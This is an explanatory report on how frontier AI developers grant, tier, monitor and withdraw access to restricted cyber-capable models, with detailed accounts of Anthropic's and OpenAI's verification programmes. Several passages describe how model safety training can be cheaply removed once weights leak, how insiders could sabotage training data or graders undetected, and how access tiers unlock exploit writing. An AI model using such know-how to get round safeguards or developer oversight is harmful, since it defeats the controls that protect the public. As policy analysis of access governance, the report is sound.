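# Vetting and access control for employees and partners of frontier AI developers: who decides and who checks

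## What is being controlled, and who can have access?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell most of their frontier models to the public, but not all. A restricted model is a model, or a version of one with fewer refusals, that its developer offers only to approved users. An access decision is a decision to grant, refuse, limit or withdraw a person's or organisation's use of a restricted model or of the developer's own internal systems. Developers make most of these decisions themselves, but the US government has had a part in some of them since June 2026. Who checks the decision-maker is a separate question from who decides, and either question can have a clear answer when the other has none.

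### Why hold a model back?

Skill at finding software flaws is the clearest example of a dual-use capability, one that serves both protection and harm. Defenders who want to repair a flaw and attackers who want to exploit it both have to find it first.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at this. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company had used it to find, by its own count, thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's own developers do not know about), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing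 tools had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine. The maintainers have since patched the flaws in all three examples, and Anthropic has published technical details for some of the patched flaws.

Such a list of flaws would be useful to both a hospital's security team and a ransomware gang. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale, but gave access to eleven named outside organisations and more than 40 others through an initiative called Project Glasswing. The fear of misuse behind this decision had a precedent. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) describes an attack, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI agents against roughly 30 targets,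 with the agents doing most of the tactical work.

A model trained to refuse all hacking would also refuse defenders, because proving that a flaw is exploitable is the same work whoever does it. Anthropic currently handles this by selling one model under two sets of rules. Its product page for *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. The public can buy Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit work in risky areas. Only vetted organisations and researchers can get Mythos, and approval mostly gives them permission to do work that Fable's safeguards restrict.

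That makes the permission valuable. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. If a developer turns a firm down, that firm may lose business to an approved rival, regardless of which firm is better.

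The idea is older than these models. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers give people controlled access to AI systems, preferably through cloud services, instead of distributing the software. The developer could then restrict how people used a system and prevent them from modifying or reverse-engineering it.

### The kinds of access

Access to a frontier model comes in several depths, and the harm that misuse could do rises roughly with the depth.

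The most limited form of access is ordinary use through an app or a programming interface, with safeguards. Attackers get only the help that the safeguards fail to block, but defenders can still do useful work. OpenAI lists threat modelling, secure code review and patching among the things its mainline models will do for any customer.

The next kind of access is use of a model with fewer refusals. Developers now mostly grant it through a trusted access programme, a standing scheme in which users apply for restricted capabilities and undergo vetting. OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak, and Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program. Depending on the level of approval, the model will help analyse malware, write working exploits or carry out a penetration test (an authorised attack to test a system's defences). An impostor with an approved account would get skilled help with real attacks.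 But the developer still runs the model on machines it controls or has contracted for, and can cut off the account.

Access to unreleased models carries more risk, because the developer's staff have them before the outside world can test them or prepare. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Some insiders also work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the safety filters of the public product.

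Access to internal code and training systems allows a slower kind of damage. Someone who can alter training data, or the automated graders that score a model during training, can shape future models. Delaney and colleagues warn that such sabotage could compound over time and be hard to detect. The saboteur might therefore leave the company long before anyone notices.

The model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the deepest level of access. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer. RAND, the research organisation, warned in a 2024 report on securing weights that a thief would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, explain that once a copy has left its control, the developer can no longer monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update the safeguards or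 shut the model down. The safeguards inside the model do not hold for long either. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with public weights, for under $200 of computing.

The ranking is rough, since an employee who wanted to make a pathogen might do more harm with an unfiltered model than with read access to the training code. The weights still belong at the end, because a developer can withdraw every other kind of access but cannot recall a copy of the weights.

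### The kinds of people

Employees and contractors have the deepest access. In security terms, they and partners' employees are insiders, people whose legitimate access could be misused or stolen. *AI Security Priorities*, a field-wide research agenda from July 2026, ranks insiders among the most significant risks for weight theft. It also describes foreign states recruiting staff, and remote workers who take IT jobs under stolen identities.

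A trusted partner is an outside organisation approved for early or restricted access. The developer approves the organisation but may know few of the staff who use that access. Individuals can also apply, including independent researchers, volunteers who maintain open-source software, and "bug bounty" hunters, who report flaws for a reward. The developer verifies the identity of both organisations and individuals through a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a practice borrowed from banking.

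Outside evaluators, by contrast, need access to find out what a model can do. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien (2026) sort this access into three levels. The lowest, "black-box" access, lets evaluators send prompts and read answers, with minimal information about the model. The highest, "white-box" access, lets them examine the model's inner workings and gives them comprehensive information about it. "Grey-box" access falls in between. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to internal models, data or staff. All of these evaluators depend on the company whose product they examine to grant access, and Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often get limited access and little time.

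Government testers also examine models. One basis for their access is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It provides for a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. A covered frontier model is one that the director of the National Security Agency designates for its cyber capabilities. The order does not define "trusted partner".

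Nationality can also affect access in any of these groups. *Deemed exports*, from the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats that release as an export to the person's home country. A foreign person is broadly anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee, and the statutory text on CustomsMobile extends the term to foreign organisations. Where the rule applies, a French engineer in San Francisco on a work visa may need a licence to see technology that a colleague with a green card can see without one.

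### One application, from criteria to appeal

An access decision has six steps: setting the criteria, vetting the applicant, deciding, granting with conditions, monitoring, and review or appeal. To see how these work, suppose the six-person security team at a water utility in a mid-sized American city has found what looks like a flaw in the software that lets engineers operate the pumps remotely. The team wants to know whether an intruder could exploit it, but the public model keeps refusing to help. The example is fairly realistic, since OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) put water and wastewater operators among the groups the company would prioritise for subsidised access, following attacks on US water systems. In this case, the utility applies to Anthropic, under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

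Anthropic wrote the admission criteria for the programme, which has three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access for teams whose core work is offensive testing, and Specialized Access for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids. Anthropic advises that Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure, and that running such infrastructure does not by itself qualify anyone for Specialized Access. Executive Order 14409 directs federal agencies to facilitate access for "local utilities", where appropriate, but sets no admission standard. Anthropic's criteria are public, so a regulator or a trade association for water utilities could check them today without the company's help.

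**Vetting the applicant.** One administrator applies for the whole utility, and Anthropic vets the application. Anthropic asks for the utility's legal name, address and registration number, a description of the security work, and the administrator's government photo ID. It may also ask the administrator for a live selfie. The utility must attest that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at sign-in) and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the sign-in method must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys will not be allowed. An outsider could check the registration number against a public register, but testing the attestation would require inspecting the utility's systems.

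Anthropic also decides on the application, and aims to do so within two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access. If the team asked for Red Team Access and met only the lower standard, Anthropic would grant Defense Access while it reviewed the rest. Specialized Access has no target time, because Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. This step is harder to check than the criteria, because a reviewer would need the utility's file, the reasons for the decision, and some comparable files to see whether Anthropic treats similar cases the same way.

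**Granting with conditions.** Anthropic sets the conditions, but the customer decides who gets access. Anthropic approves the utility only for internal work, so it may test its own pumps but needs separate approval to sell testing to the next town. Anthropic prohibits attempts to cause physical damage or knock services offline in every tier. The utility's administrator picks the users. On a Team plan, a subscription for smaller organisations, every user gets the access automatically, including the billing clerk. On larger plans, the administrator assigns it by role or workspace. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users and Specialized Access up to 25, while Defense Access has no default limit. Anthropic checks the identity of the person who applies, but its instructions describe no separate identity check for the colleagues that person adds. The utility's own auditors could compare the list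 of users with the list of people who do security work, and Anthropic could ask for that comparison.

**Monitoring.** Anthropic requires customers to let it retain data so that it can monitor for misuse. The default for Mythos models is 30 days. Automated systems raise flags, and by default people review them. Customers already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for internal use, which leaves less of a record to examine later. The utility can keep its own logs and monitor its own staff. To check whether Anthropic follows up on its flags, an outside body would need records that only Anthropic and the customer have.

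**Review or appeal.** Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. If it refuses the utility, the team can reapply to the company after seven days, but Anthropic describes no appeal to anyone outside the company. The utility also could not sue under the executive order, because the order's final section disclaims any right enforceable against the United States "or any other person". An ombudsman, a regulator or an industry panel could in principle review these decisions.

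### Checking a model and checking a decision

Outsiders already test frontier models, but testing a model is different from overseeing who gets access to it. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes evaluations from audits. Evaluations are systematic assessments of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts. An audit is a formal review, by the organisation itself or an independent third party, of whether an organisation or system conforms to standards, policies or procedures.

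An evaluation of Mythos 5.2 could establish how well it breaks into pump controllers, but not whether Anthropic was right to turn the water utility down or whether an approved "security consultancy" was a front for somebody else. Even white-box access to the model, which Charnock and colleagues put at the top of their scale, would not answer those questions, because the evidence is in user lists, usage records and application files, including those of refused applicants. A developer could give evaluators complete access to its model without showing anyone these records.

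Toh and Jain also distinguish how capable a system may be from who may have access to a given capability. Developers now classify their systems under their own published frameworks, an approach Toh and Jain call fast but lacking in independent verification. They would prefer an independent body to certify each system's tier and set the access conditions for each tier. The developer would then no longer set the criteria, but someone would still have to check whether it had applied them properly to a particular utility at a particular time.

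Independent review means that a decision is examined by a body that took no part in it and that the decision-maker can neither control nor silence. Adding a second decider does not provide this. When Anthropic and the US government review a Specialized Access application together, the second reviewer may well catch mistakes, but a refused applicant who then complained to the government would be complaining to one of the institutions that reviewed the application.

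## How do developers choose which organisations get a restricted model?

The water utility can apply for Mythos under written rules because Anthropic opened the model to applications in October 2026. For the six months before that, Anthropic chose organisations mostly from its own list, and Axios reported that organisations spent the first two months lobbying to get onto it.

### Project Glasswing

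Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven outside partners. They were the cloud companies Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. All eleven are headquartered in the United States. Its announcement did not name the 40 or more other organisations, saying only that they build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (chunks of text, often parts of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Partners were to share information and best practice with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

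In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The additions expanded the programme's coverage of the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware industries. Many were vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits whose code other organisations depend on. Anthropic declined to name the new members, but a spokesperson said they included government organisations, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026). The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

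A week later Anthropic upgraded the partners to Mythos 5, in collaboration with the US government. On 6 October it merged Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the program's three tiers, all of which now include Mythos models. The same rules cover the newer Mythos 5.2, which costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the April price. Anthropic runs a separate verification programme for life scientists.

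Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access, the least restricted tier, without reapproval for the models they already use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). New applicants to that tier must show that they have authority to test systems such as power grids, and must list the work they cannot do in the tier below. Anthropic admitted the Glasswing members because of the importance of the software they maintain, so some of them may hold the widest permissions it grants without ever having shown that they need them.

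The choice of tier makes a large difference to what a customer can do. Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 5.5 model on ten multi-stage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. For a user outside the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that this is about the same success rate as with no cyber safeguards. On this test, at least, the largest difference is between Defense and Red Team Access, and Specialized Access adds very little.

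### Which reasons has Anthropic published?

In June, Anthropic gave its clearest reason for its choice of partners. It wrote that a successful attack on the code of any of its new partners could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

This describes the organisations that Anthropic chose, but it is not a rule for choosing them. "Most" means that some partners fall below the figure. Anthropic did not explain in the announcement how it reached the estimate, or whether "affect" means losing electricity or having to change a password. The figure also favours size, because even the complete collapse of a payment system serving a country of ten million people would fall well below 100 million.

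The published reason also does not obviously explain why Anthropic admitted ENISA, a public agency that does not maintain widely used software. Anthropic admitted it after weeks of pressure. The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states had demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments relied on. No European institution could see the findings. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic had also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA representatives, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that by 1 June Anthropic had told the European Commission that ENISA could join. The sequence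 does not prove that the pressure decided the matter, since there are good reasons to give a cybersecurity agency access. But Anthropic probably based its decision on something other than the reach of ENISA's code.

Anthropic also made the June partners meet security requirements before they got access, but did not list them in the announcement. In the current programme, Anthropic requires an organisation seeking Red Team Access to attest that it has phishing-resistant sign-in, company-controlled devices, controls on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices.

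An applicant for Red Team Access must also prove that it does this kind of work. A security firm needs one recognised credential, such as full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams or a recent credit in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities for reporting a flaw. A smaller firm with no such credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, two testers with offensive-security certificates, and a recent client reference or a redacted report or contract. A company's in-house team needs evidence of a wider security programme, and a paid bug bounty that has run for 12 months is enough. Anthropic warns that fitting one of these descriptions does not guarantee approval.

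These are minimum conditions, and an outsider can check many of them. Anthropic does not disclose in its rules or Glasswing announcements how it chooses between qualified applicants, how many it has refused and why, or who approves the decision. It also does not describe any way to appeal to someone outside the company. Without information about refusals, an outsider who finds that an admitted partner looks deserving still cannot tell whether Anthropic turned away an equally deserving rival.

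### Does buying through a cloud company change the test?

From the start, Glasswing partners could use Mythos Preview directly from Anthropic or through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. If each cloud company vetted its own customers, the effective standard for access would be that of the most lenient company.

Under the current rules, a cloud customer applies in Anthropic's own verification portal and runs a command to prove that it administers the cloud account. Anthropic then decides, and access to Mythos starts about five business days after approval. Other companies' platforms that run on Claude can offer the two lower tiers. They give the customer an enrolment link, but the application still goes to Anthropic. Anthropic's instructions don't mention a separate suitability test by the reseller.

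The conditions after approval differ by cloud platform. On Google's agent platform, a customer has to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. The programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default, but Amazon Bedrock does not yet support this, so for now Anthropic limits the programme on Bedrock to organisations that already have an exemption from data retention.

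Anthropic is stricter about security firms that would pass the model's help on to clients. Each service needs its own approval, and a named company officer must sign off on it. In a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude and hand over finished work, and the client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products in which customers cannot direct the model, but it does not yet accept any product that lets them prompt it.

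### How does OpenAI choose?

OpenAI started with a standing scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it introduced in early February 2026, two months before Glasswing, according to CRN's *Anthropic-OpenAI Race Obscures The Real Cybersecurity Breakdown*. On 30 April it restricted a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders. Shortly before, OpenAI had criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos, according to a TechCrunch headline quoted by the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). Axios reports that by June OpenAI was vetting researchers and organisations for access to a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, so that they could hunt for bugs, study malware and reverse-engineer attacks.

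OpenAI also approached some institutions itself, before they had to press for access. While European officials were pressing Anthropic for Mythos, George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led OpenAI's side of the discussions, wrote to the European Commission to offer access to OpenAI's model. He said the company had also begun contacting member states to protect Europe's institutions, utilities and important infrastructure, an aim close to Anthropic's stated purpose.

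Google's Gemini models compete with Claude, but in Glasswing Google both uses Mythos as a partner and sells it as a cloud company.

### Giving defenders more than attackers

The idea behind these schemes is called "differential access". *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), published ten months before Glasswing, defines it as shaping access to AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities so as to advantage defenders, and gives fairly detailed guidance on how to do it. The paper argues that if a developer refuses everyone, defenders will be unprepared for attackers, who may steal a model, build their own or use an open one that is only slightly worse.

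The report proposes three approaches. Under "Promote Access", a developer makes a lower-risk capability as widely available as it can. Under "Manage Access", it gives different users different permissions. Under "Deny by Default", which the report reserves for the most dangerous capabilities, it gives access only to a select few defenders.

A developer first rates the model's cyber skill on a scale borrowed from the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The model's highest score in any one area becomes its overall rating. The developer then rates each defender's criticality (how much depends on the organisation) and maturity (how securely it operates and how well it could use the model). Organisations high on both, such as the makers of major operating systems, are called "Keystone Defenders" and get priority. Critical organisations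 with low maturity, including many infrastructure operators, also get priority, but with extra support. Mature organisations that are less critical, such as security researchers, come second.

Under Promote Access, the water utility's team would get an answer about the suspected flaw in its pump software the same day, and so would anyone planning to attack the pumps. Under Manage Access, the report's sample middle tier would allow a working demonstration of the flaw but not a detailed plan for attacking a chosen target. That is about what the team needs, but it would have to be secure enough to be trusted with the tool and have someone who can use it. Under Deny by Default, the utility would probably get no direct access. The model's operator might instead share the flaws it had found, or run simulated attacks for a few keystone organisations.

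For operators like this one, the report relies heavily on suppliers. In its energy-sector example, developers give early access to the companies that sell security products to operators, because an operator gains little from access if it lacks the staff to use it. The same reasoning applies to the pumps, since the company that wrote the control software can repair it for every utility that bought it, while the utility can protect only itself. Anthropic has supported both suppliers and operators. Many of its June partners were suppliers, and in October Anthropic (2026) announced a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which sends engineers on site along with the models.

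Glasswing closely resembles one of the report's example schemes, a small coalition of Keystone Defenders who use AI to find and fix flaws in their own products. The report's table of examples lists government agencies as well as Apple, Microsoft, Linux, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike and Cisco. All six named examples became launch partners, with the Linux Foundation representing Linux. This is decent evidence that Anthropic could have chosen the partners on its April list on security grounds alone.

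It is harder to say how well the list worked. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. The partners' figures come from only 33 reports, and ETV Bharat notes that organisations sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. But flaws can remain unpatched after they are found, and Anthropic wrote in October that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The numbers also cannot show whether a different 200 organisations would have done better.

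### The head start over competitors

Anthropic described Glasswing as giving its partners' defenders "a head start" over attackers. Glasswing also gave the partners a head start over their competitors.

Madhavi Singh develops this objection in *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, an article for ProMarket, a competition-policy publication at the University of Chicago. Google could use Mythos to secure its browser while rival browser makers could not, and CrowdStrike had access that smaller security firms lacked. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were also left out, and Singh found it unclear how anyone decided what counted as critical infrastructure.

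Singh argues that this could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements between firms that restrain trade. The partners' exchange of technical information could align their behaviour in the market, and a court could treat the consortium as a group of firms jointly refusing to deal with outsiders.

The second theory depends on who decided which organisations to exclude. US law generally lets a single company choose its own customers, so Anthropic has a stronger defence if it made the decision alone. Anthropic wrote that the June expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with existing partners and others. Advice from the partners on using the model safely would be harmless, but Singh's case becomes much stronger if they had a say in which of their rivals got it. Anthropic has not described their role in enough detail to tell.

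Singh proposes that the companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which gives its view of a planned collaboration. The department could then limit what partners share, what they use the model for and how long exclusivity lasts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it quickly issued such letters for medical suppliers cooperating on protective equipment. A letter makes later enforcement much less likely but does not rule it out.

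Singh also complained that the consortium operated without government oversight. That complaint is out of date, since Anthropic now reviews new applicants for Specialized Access with the US government. However, a security review does not cover whether a small antivirus company has lost customers.

The head start has shrunk as well. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic released Fable 5, the first public version, on 9 June, less than three months after it had considered the technology too disruptive for more than a handful of organisations. Fable 5 was less useful to security firms because it passed some cybersecurity requests to an older model. Most outsiders had to wait until October for offensive testing. A firm that Anthropic refuses today can also try OpenAI. Anthropic lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61% on a test of multi-stage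 cyber operations, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2, although each lab used its own set of tasks.

### Partners with more than one role

Some conflicts of interest are publicly documented. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners, and all three sell access to Mythos through their cloud platforms. Amazon and Google are long-standing investors in Anthropic, and Microsoft and Nvidia announced investments in November 2025. These companies gain if Anthropic does well, and Anthropic depends on some of them for distribution.

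Nobody has produced evidence that these ties got anyone a place, so that part remains a suspicion. The big cloud companies would appear on almost any list of organisations whose software matters, as they do in *Asymmetry by Design*, so their inclusion doesn't show whether the selection was biased. Borderline cases would be a better test. If Anthropic admitted a large customer in June and refused a non-customer with similar reach and security, that would suggest the ties mattered, but checking it would require the files on refused organisations and the names of the 150.

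### Small maintainers and poorer countries

In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos, at most one for every thousand on that estimate. *Asymmetry by Design* had warned that restrictive schemes could widen the gap between well-funded defenders and frequently targeted organisations with little money for security, such as schools and water utilities. David Solomon, chief executive of Goldman Sachs, which was testing Mythos, said in June that companies should share information about such models more widely, according to Reuters.

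Anthropic has responded to the complaint about small maintainers in stages. In April it gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and let maintainers apply for access through a separate programme. Since October, individual maintainers have been able to apply for Defense Access, and any open-source project can ask for free, regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models. The scans may be more useful because volunteers don't have to learn a new tool, though someone still has to fix the flaws found. Individuals remain ineligible for Red Team Access.

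Much less is known about access for poorer countries. Anthropic has not named the 15 or more countries in the June expansion, though it said it intended to extend its geographical reach much further. The European case is discouraging, because some of the world's richest governments needed weeks of public pressure to get one agency admitted, and few poorer countries could exert as much. The current rules are more favourable, since a small testing firm anywhere can in principle qualify with two certified testers and some paperwork, but it is not known whether such firms are admitted.

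### Is the scarcity commercial?

Singh reports that some critics see the alarm around Mythos as a marketing gimmick, and recalls that OpenAI held back GPT-2 as potentially too dangerous, but the predicted large-scale harms did not appear when it was released. The timing of Anthropic's announcement of the June expansion is also grounds for suspicion. The company had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing the day before. It wrote in the announcement that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release, as far as it knew. A week later it released Fable 5. Axios observed that selective access lets the companies keep dangerous skills in trusted hands while making money from them.

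Anthropic argues that attackers have long had the advantage and that early access helps defenders catch up, as an official told Axios for *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The flaws were real, whether or not they were useful as publicity. The company also gave away a lot of usage, then cut the price and admitted more customers, which would be unusual if it were trying to profit from scarcity. It may still have had a commercial motive, since free credits also win customers and publicity helps a company about to list its shares.

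A shortage of computing power could explain some of Anthropic's caution in April. The security expert Bruce Schneier told the Financial Times that the company was already struggling to meet demand and might lack the capacity to share Mythos more widely, according to a summary by AI Directory. But a shortage cannot explain the restrictions that remain, because anyone can now buy the same underlying model under the name Fable, and lifting the safeguards for one more customer takes hardly any extra computing power.

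## How are individual applicants and their accounts vetted?

OpenAI and Anthropic both let freelance researchers who hunt for software flaws apply for models with fewer refusals, at least for cybersecurity. These researchers have no compliance department and no contract with an AI company, and colleagues may know them only by a nickname. The companies check who the applicant is and how well the account is protected, and then monitor what the account does.

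### How OpenAI's programme grew

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable model for cyber work at the time. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could come from a defender or an attacker. To address this, OpenAI let users who verified their identity use the model with fewer obstacles. Security teams that wanted an even more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme.

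On 14 April OpenAI added more tiers and introduced a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest. It had trained the model to refuse fewer requests and to analyse compiled software without the source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the changes as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but at first it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who had missed the February launch, found the announcement hard to follow.

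GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the access levels using a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a tool for attacking live targets and tested it on a local server.

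In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme, now called Daybreak Access, into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for authorised attack work. The newest model in the scheme, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November. OpenAI rates the model's cyber capabilities "Critical", the highest level in the company's risk framework, and offers it only to some Red customers.

### Applying for Daybreak Blue

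Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires a paid ChatGPT plan, a stricter sign-in setting called Advanced Account Security and a physical security key before the applicant can start the identity check. Persona, an identity-verification company, handles that check. It covers a government ID, know-your-customer checks and other signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI refuses anyone under 18 and does not offer the programme in every region.

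OpenAI says it considers risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, in addition to checking identity. It warns that approval is not automatic and that buying something from the company does not guarantee it.

When a company applies, any user can start the application, but an administrator has to submit it. OpenAI may examine the organisation instead of checking each person's identity. An employee of an approved company may therefore never have to show OpenAI a passport, even though a freelancer doing the same work does.

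In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the setting that reduces refusals for approved researchers is off by default. Until they turn it on, they get the same refusals as everyone else.

### What does each tier unlock?

OpenAI's rules in late November 2026 were as follows.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
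| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

A freelancer who has passed every check therefore gets no extra help from OpenAI's newest general models. Blue is still useful on the older ones for work such as analysing malware or confirming that a fix works, but it allows almost no offensive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with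 Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% with Red. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in a later test of remote attacks, and GPT-6 Astra with Blue refused them all.

An impostor who passes the individual identity check gains fairly little that would help in an attack. OpenAI grants Red, the more dangerous permission, to organisations. It says that some individuals may have Red as an exception, but it provides no form for requesting one.

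Some researchers say the limits on Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can use models with public weights and remove the safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports this complaint, citing TechCrunch. The complaint is strongest for freelancers, who cannot avoid the limits by applying for Red.

### Keeping the account secure, and losing access

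An identity check links a real person to an account only at the time of the check. It doesn't stop a thief from taking over the account later, and an approved account is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one.

From 1 September 2026, OpenAI required individuals to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, with existing users given until 1 October. This passkey is a secret stored on a physical device that signs a new challenge at each login, so a fake login page cannot collect anything it could reuse. OpenAI does not accept passkeys on phones or in password managers for this purpose, and it checks the key's model using a signed statement from the key. It has been less strict with organisations, which it allowed in May to attest that their own single sign-on resisted phishing.

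A user who turns off Advanced Account Security, or no longer has a qualifying key on the account, can lose approval. Fixing the problem does not restore approval, so the user has to verify their identity again and go through another review, which may end in refusal. Someone who loses a key can use a saved recovery key and then wait 48 hours, but support staff cannot reset the password or bypass the setting. This is harsh on forgetful users, but impostors would be likely to target a helpdesk that could restore access.

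OpenAI also removed access from Blue accounts affected by a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and told those users to reapply under the current requirements, but did not promise to readmit them.

### How does Anthropic vet individuals?

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began more simply, with a form called *Cyber Use Case* that people could use to request an adjustment if the safeguards had blocked their legitimate work. One researcher described in the AppSec Santa newsletter was blocked in the morning and approved within three hours. Anthropic may have been looking for public work tied to a named organisation, such as published research or credit for finding flaws, but this is the newsletter's guess from a few early cases.

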